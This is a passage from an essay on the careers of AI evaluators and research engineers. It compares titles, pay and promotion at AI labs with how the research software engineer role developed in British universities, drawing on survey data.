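At Anthropic, the title "research engineer" covers quite different mixtures of work. Some research engineers do work closer to building. In a 2025 post about evaluating risks, Anthropic gave examples such as running thousands of evaluations in containers at once and cutting analysis time from days to minutes. Applicants did not need previous AI research experience. For its alignment team, by contrast, Anthropic wanted a research engineer who could describe themselves as "both a scientist and an engineer".

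Anthropic's model evaluations post paid $300,000 to $405,000 in January 2026 and $320,000 to $485,000 in the spring. The upper figures are close to METR's, but base salaries understate the difference between the two employers because Anthropic's staff also get equity, which METR can't offer as a non-profit.

Google DeepMind has separate titles for research engineers and research scientists. *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment, DeepMind* (2026) requires at least a bachelor's degree or equivalent practical experience, although the job includes designing new ways to measure risk. *Senior Research Scientist, Frontier AI, DeepMind* (2026) requires at least a PhD or equivalent experience, plus two years of leading a research agenda. The comparison is imperfect because the scientist's post is senior and isn't specifically about evaluation. Still, someone who has spent years making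 other people's experiments work could find the scientist's requirements harder to meet than the engineer's.

The AI Security Institute has separate job descriptions for scientists and engineers but pays them on the same scale. Scientists usually pick the questions, design the experiments and are responsible for the conclusions, while engineers usually lead execution and are responsible for reliability, speed and reproducibility. Staff can combine the two roles or alternate between them. The institute also offered the same salary range, £85,000 to £135,000, for both jobs in two earlier job postings, *Research Scientist, AISI* and *Research Engineer, AISI*.

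A large part of this pay is a "technical allowance" on top of the normal civil service salary. At Level 7 the allowance is £70,395 of the £145,000, and the base salary is the same as at Level 6. The AI Security Institute tells applicants that the allowance is part of their ordinary pay, but it calculates its pension contributions only from the base salary. The allowance presumably exists because private companies pay technical staff so much. Both scientists and engineers receive it.

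The institute may not value both kinds of work equally, even though it pays the same for them. In the red team post, it listed publications at leading conferences as a sign of a good fit for either job. It also said it was open to hiring at "junior, senior, staff and principal research scientist levels", but didn't name equivalent levels for engineers. This may just be loose drafting, but an engineering applicant could reasonably ask what evidence a promotion to principal would require.

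### What a shared title changes, and what it leaves

When engineers and researchers share a title, nobody can turn down a colleague's proposal just because the colleague is called an engineer, and people can change how much engineering and research they do without applying for a different job. This helps in evaluation, where debugging a grader can turn into redefining the benchmark.

Teams whose members all share a title still need someone to lead. At Apollo, Alex Meinke coordinated the evals team's research agenda in early 2026 with guidance from Hobbhahn, while team members led individual projects. METR kept its stream leads. An evaluator with the same title as everyone else may still have little influence over which evaluations the organisation builds.

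It's also unclear who gets listed first on papers, which matters because publication credit helps people get their next job. Piskala quotes Anthropic's statement that all its papers have engineers as authors, "and often as first author". That is encouraging, but it comes from the company's own 2023 careers page and includes no count. METR's and Apollo's job advertisements don't include their rules for author order, though METR does want people in evaluation execution to contribute to its write-ups and ideally to be strong writers.

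The title "member of technical staff" may also be less useful to someone who leaves, because a new employer can't tell from it whether the person chose questions, kept servers running or did both. Someone moving from METR's evaluation execution to a senior scientist's job at DeepMind would still have to show two years of leading a research agenda. Moving in the other direction may be easier, because METR's *Careers* describes a process built around coding tests, take-home work and a paid trial of about two days. Apollo likewise uses a take-home test and interviews based on the job. Such tests help people whose best work is in private code, since they have little else to show.

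Nearly all of this evidence comes from job advertisements, which show what employers want from new staff but not whom they later promote. No survey of evaluators' pay, promotion or authorship seems to exist, and the few first-hand accounts come from related jobs. Piskala cites a new research scientist at Meta who, despite the title, had essentially a software engineer's interview for a job that was mainly writing software for internal systems and tools. Accounts of DeepMind from a few years ago conflict. Some engineers there reportedly found it hard to lead projects because of their title, while other engineers, on its safety staff, did lead them.

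### The case for separate ladders

Separate ladders can protect engineers. If everyone competes on one ladder and most of the people deciding promotions are researchers, they may favour papers, the achievements they know best. An engineer who spent the year preventing broken evaluations could have less to show than a colleague who published one good result. On an engineering ladder, an employer can make reliability an explicit criterion for promotion. The same concern led British universities to seek a separate title for people who write research software.

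Clear roles also help when a result matters. If a test stops a company from releasing a model, the company will want to know who is responsible for the conclusion and who checked that the software worked. The AI Security Institute's descriptions make this clear from the start. Apollo's joint title doesn't separate the two responsibilities, but a team can still assign them for each project.

Removing the titles might also change less than people hope. If scientists lead more projects because they have more research experience, the same people would probably lead under a single title. But with separate ladders, an employer may keep judging an engineer's ability by title even after the engineer has gained that experience.

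That shortcut is especially risky in evaluation, because engineers often learn something about the measurement that nobody knew when the project began. The institute pays both jobs on the same scale, says what each is responsible for, and lets people alternate between them, which seems the most sensible of the approaches described here. But it works only if an engineer who spends a year repairing graders and shows that an important result was wrong gets as much credit toward promotion as they would for a paper about it.

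## Research software engineers: what a new job title changed in universities

Some AI organisations have been merging the titles of researcher and engineer, but in the years after 2012 British universities established a new one, research software engineer. Before then, universities had almost no jobs for people whose main work was writing software for research. Research groups usually hired them as postdoctoral researchers, a temporary post for people who have recently finished a PhD. Brett, Croucher and colleagues (2017), in *Research Software Engineers*, call the result a paradox, because these people wrote software but universities judged them on research they didn't conduct. The more they helped colleagues with code, the less time they had for the papers that could have earned them a promotion or a permanent contract.

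Funding rules discouraged universities from describing the job honestly in grant applications. A university could not recover the full cost of employing a software expert on a grant, so it received more money if the application called that person a researcher.

### The name

In March 2012 the Software Sustainability Institute, a British organisation that promotes better research software, held a workshop at Queen's College, Oxford, where a small group asked why academia had no career for software developers. *A not-so-brief history of Research Software Engineers* (Hettrick, 2016) says the developers lacked a name for their role, a more basic problem than their lack of recognition. When the institute examined 10,000 academic job adverts in 2014, it found 400 related to software development, with almost 200 different titles.

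The founders may not have settled on the name at the workshop. At the end of that month, Gorissen (2012) was still asking in *The researcher programmer* whether this was "a new species", and a participant complained in notes published by DevCSI that the species had no formal name.

Later that year, members of the group presented *The Research Software Engineer* (Baxter, Chue Hong and colleagues, 2012), which used the new title for someone who combines professional software engineering with a deep understanding of a research subject. They estimated that the training takes at least a decade, after which there was no position to move into beyond a postdoctoral post. They also described a spectrum with the "researcher-developer" at one end, a researcher at heart who writes a lot of code and would like credit for it comparable to credit for a paper. At the other end is the research software engineer,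 who enjoys writing code well and wants recognition for tools that other people rely on.

Baxter and colleagues wanted funders to treat these engineers as "researcher-equivalent". They also wanted the panels of the Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment of university research, to give software proper weight alongside papers.

### Association, fellowships and central teams

The institute began campaigning for the role in January 2013. Later that year 56 people came to a first workshop and voted unanimously to form an association. It had 160 members within three months and 735 by late 2016. This was still a small part of the workforce, since Brett and colleagues estimated from job adverts that as many as 14,000 posts in British academia required software skills. A charity replaced the association in March 2019, according to the Society of Research Software Engineering's *History*.

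Hettrick dates one turning point to the summer of 2014, when Ashley Towers, a stranger to the campaign, announced on Twitter that Towers's official job title was now "Research Software Engineer". Two years later, the first conference sold out months in advance and drew 202 people from 14 countries.

Most research groups need some help with software but can't keep an engineer busy all year. In late 2012, University College London (UCL) pooled its engineers in a central team that researchers could hire from for particular projects. A central team can keep its engineers when a project ends, and once it is large enough to need senior members, it can promote them too. By 2016, some teams like this had 10 to 15 engineers.

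Progress varied between universities. In *A (Brief) History of Research Software Engineering* (2025), Turner, who heads the team at Newcastle, calls 2016 to 2018 "the wilderness years". Turner places the team's "growing up", with specialist and senior technical roles, in 2023 to 2025.

National funding helped start several teams. In 2015 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), one of Britain's public research funders, offered three fellowships, each paying for a fellow and one member of staff for five years. It received 211 applications and increased the budget to fund seven fellowships.

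The career ladder for research software engineers now has more levels, at least on paper. The Society of Research Software Engineering's *The growth of Research Software Engineering* (2024) lists levels from junior to director or professor. Engineers who work alone inside a research group have less access to this ladder, and there are many of them. In the Software Sustainability Institute's *World* results for 2022, 47% of respondents did not belong to a dedicated software group.

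### What the surveys found

The Software Sustainability Institute has surveyed research software engineers since 2016, at first only in Britain. Its *Overview* reports 1,324 participants in 2022. It analysed the 997 who wrote research software or led people who did, and compared them with 995 from 2018. The contract figures below come from the institute's *Current employment*, and the credit figures from its *Publications and citations* (2022). The credit question asked respondents what usually happens when their software contributes to a paper.

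| | 2018 | 2022 | Answers in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent contract, UK | 47% | 67% | 163 |
| Permanent contract, all countries | 45% | 55% | 939 |
| Named as co-author, UK | 51% | 59% | 135 |
| Named as co-author, all countries | 47% | 54% | 783 |
| Named as main author, all countries | 5.6% | 5.5% | 783 |
| Not mentioned at all, all countries | 21% | 16% | 783 |

The British rise in permanent contracts is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. The British rise in co-authorship is about 1.4 standard errors and could easily be chance. The worldwide figures are harder to compare because the mix of countries changed. In 2018 only 55 participants came from outside the eight countries with their own questionnaires, while in 2022 France and Finland alone supplied 135. People also choose whether to answer, and engineers in established teams are probably more likely to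 hear about the survey.

A permanent contract can also be less secure than it sounds. Of the 109 British respondents who had one in 2022, 46 held posts that depended on project money.

Respondents were fairly happy with their work but not with their prospects. In the Software Sustainability Institute's *Job satisfaction*, only the questions about progression drew clearly negative answers. *Requirements Engineering for Research Software* (2024), which summarises the 2022 survey, adds that engineers saw limited recognition outside their own group. Respondents to another survey, in the Society of Research Software Engineering's *RSE Landscape Review* (2022), felt fairly secure in their current jobs but much less secure about their careers.

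The institute ran the survey again in 2026. *RSE Survey Data Release* (Donnay, 2026) reports more than 950 responses from 55 countries. The institute released the data in June and planned to publish detailed analyses over the following year.

### How much the title did

Some of the changes had started before the title could have had much effect. Baxter and colleagues' 2012 paper, which proposed the title, mentions that UCL and Bristol were creating software groups and that EPSRC had announced software fellowships that year. UCL's team didn't use the new title at first, and in November 2012 its leader signed *The craftsperson and the scholar* (Hetherington, 2012) as "Research Software Development Team Leader". Brett and colleagues also found that national laboratories, which had more freedom than universities over the jobs they could create, employed software experts on a formal career path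 and seemed to keep them longer.

Demand for software was strong too. In a survey of 15 research-intensive universities that Brett and colleagues cite, 92% of researchers used research software and 67% said it was fundamental to their work. But demand alone had not produced careers. According to the DevCSI notes, EPSRC had spent £9 million a year on software over the previous five years, about 1% of its £950 million budget for 2012–13.

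The title's clearest effect was to help people organise. Employers could advertise for research software engineers, applicants could search for the job, and funders could offer fellowships in it. Brett and colleagues, who helped lead the campaign, call the name "merely a catalyst" for a role that had existed for years. The Alan Turing Institute gives the title and the campaign more credit, and cites a £10.2 million public grant to the Software Sustainability Institute in 2024 as a sign of how widely people now recognise the role.

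Comparing countries gives a little more evidence. Between 2018 and 2022, the share of respondents with permanent contracts rose by 20 percentage points in Britain, 10 in the United States and 5 in Germany. We would expect a larger rise in Britain if the British campaign worked. But the fellowships and many of the central teams were British too, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the job title from that of the funding. In 2018, 68% of American respondents already had permanent contracts, slightly more than the British share in 2022, so a country evidently didn't need Britain's campaign to offer permanent jobs.

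The surveys can't settle the question because they are open to anyone who writes research software, whatever their title. Comparing people who do similar work in the same university, with and without the title, would give much better evidence. I suspect that the title made it easier to ask for career paths, and that these came mainly from central teams with their own funding.

### The risk of a service role

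Some academics opposed the campaign because they saw software developers only as technicians. Hettrick thought this was snobbery about technicians as well as developers. But a separate title can reinforce the attitude, because when one member of a project is called the engineer, people can easily assume that the ideas should come from someone else. Pooling engineers in a central team may add to the problem, since researchers can hire them after deciding what to study.

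Katz and McHenry describe supporting one or more researchers as the "traditional" role of a research software engineer, though they acknowledge that the word is ironic for such a new job. The founders had hoped for something closer to a partnership. Baxter and colleagues said the work was more than that of a technician or contract programmer. Brett and colleagues argued that giving an engineer a specification and waiting for the finished program suits research badly, because the problem has often changed by the time the program is ready.

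The survey results partly support the criticism. The share of engineers who regularly change the researchers they work with rose from 38% to 46% between 2018 and 2022. Engineers also became co-authors more often over that period, but the share who were usually main authors stayed at about one in eighteen. This is roughly what one would expect if engineers were getting better credit for helping with other people's projects, or if they preferred building tools to leading papers.

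Research software engineers don't all want the same thing. In 2022, 33% wanted to spend more time on research and 30% more time developing software. For someone at the engineering end of Baxter and colleagues' spectrum, a separate title offers promotion for work they already like. A researcher-developer has more to lose, because moving to an engineering post could make it harder to return to a research career.

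Working inside a research group brings an engineer closer to the science, but it also has drawbacks. About half of survey respondents in 2022 worked on software that depended on a single person, so the project would be in trouble if that person left. Donnay (2026), in *RSE Data Competition Winner Announced*, describes an analysis in which Tom Wilson and Liam Berrisford used the survey data to argue that a central team is likely to reduce both this risk and burnout.

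### How far AI evaluators resemble them

Pay is an obvious difference between research software engineers and AI evaluators. Of 147 British research software engineers who answered the salary question in 2022, 53% reported less than £43,325 and 14% reported £58,172 or more. Salaries started at £65,000 in the AI Security Institute's 2026 advertisement for its red team and at £100,000 for Apollo's evals jobs. The figures are three or four years apart, but ordinary pay rises would not close a gap that large. Universities have mostly had to attract engineers in other ways, and only 3% of respondents worldwide named salary as their main reason for taking the job. AI evaluators can often use competing offers to improve their position, whatever their job title.

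Evaluators' employers can also change job titles more easily than universities can. In Britain, 79% of the research software engineers surveyed worked at universities, where a new career path may need approval from personnel and finance departments and outside funders. METR reorganised its job titles several times in 2026. A campaign for a new evaluator's title would meet less resistance than the campaign in universities did, but it would probably achieve less, since evaluators already have well-paid jobs to apply for.

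A research software engineer's program usually contributes to a paper about something else, such as a disease or a star, and the engineer may not be named as an author, whereas evaluators can write a paper about the benchmark itself. NeurIPS has a track for such papers. Evaluators at companies often don't need publications, though the AI Security Institute counts them in an applicant's favour.

The comparison is weakest on design. Research software engineers usually build tools to answer a question from another field, although they do make design decisions and errors in their code can ruin a result. Someone who writes an evaluation's tasks and grader decides what counts as success, which is part of the question. Treating evaluators as a service team would therefore be riskier, because the people who asked for a grader might never learn what its author had decided for them. A central pool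 would better suit work such as METR's cloud infrastructure job. There seem to be no survey figures on how much time evaluators spend on design. About half of research software engineers spent most of their time developing software, and about 30% spent most of it on research.

Evaluators who work at universities are the closest match to the programmers of 2012. Like them, a postdoctoral researcher who maintains a laboratory's benchmark has a temporary contract and a career that depends on papers, and repairing the benchmark earns little credit. In Britain this researcher can now apply for a research software engineer's job. The job may well be permanent, but it could come with less say over what the benchmark measures.
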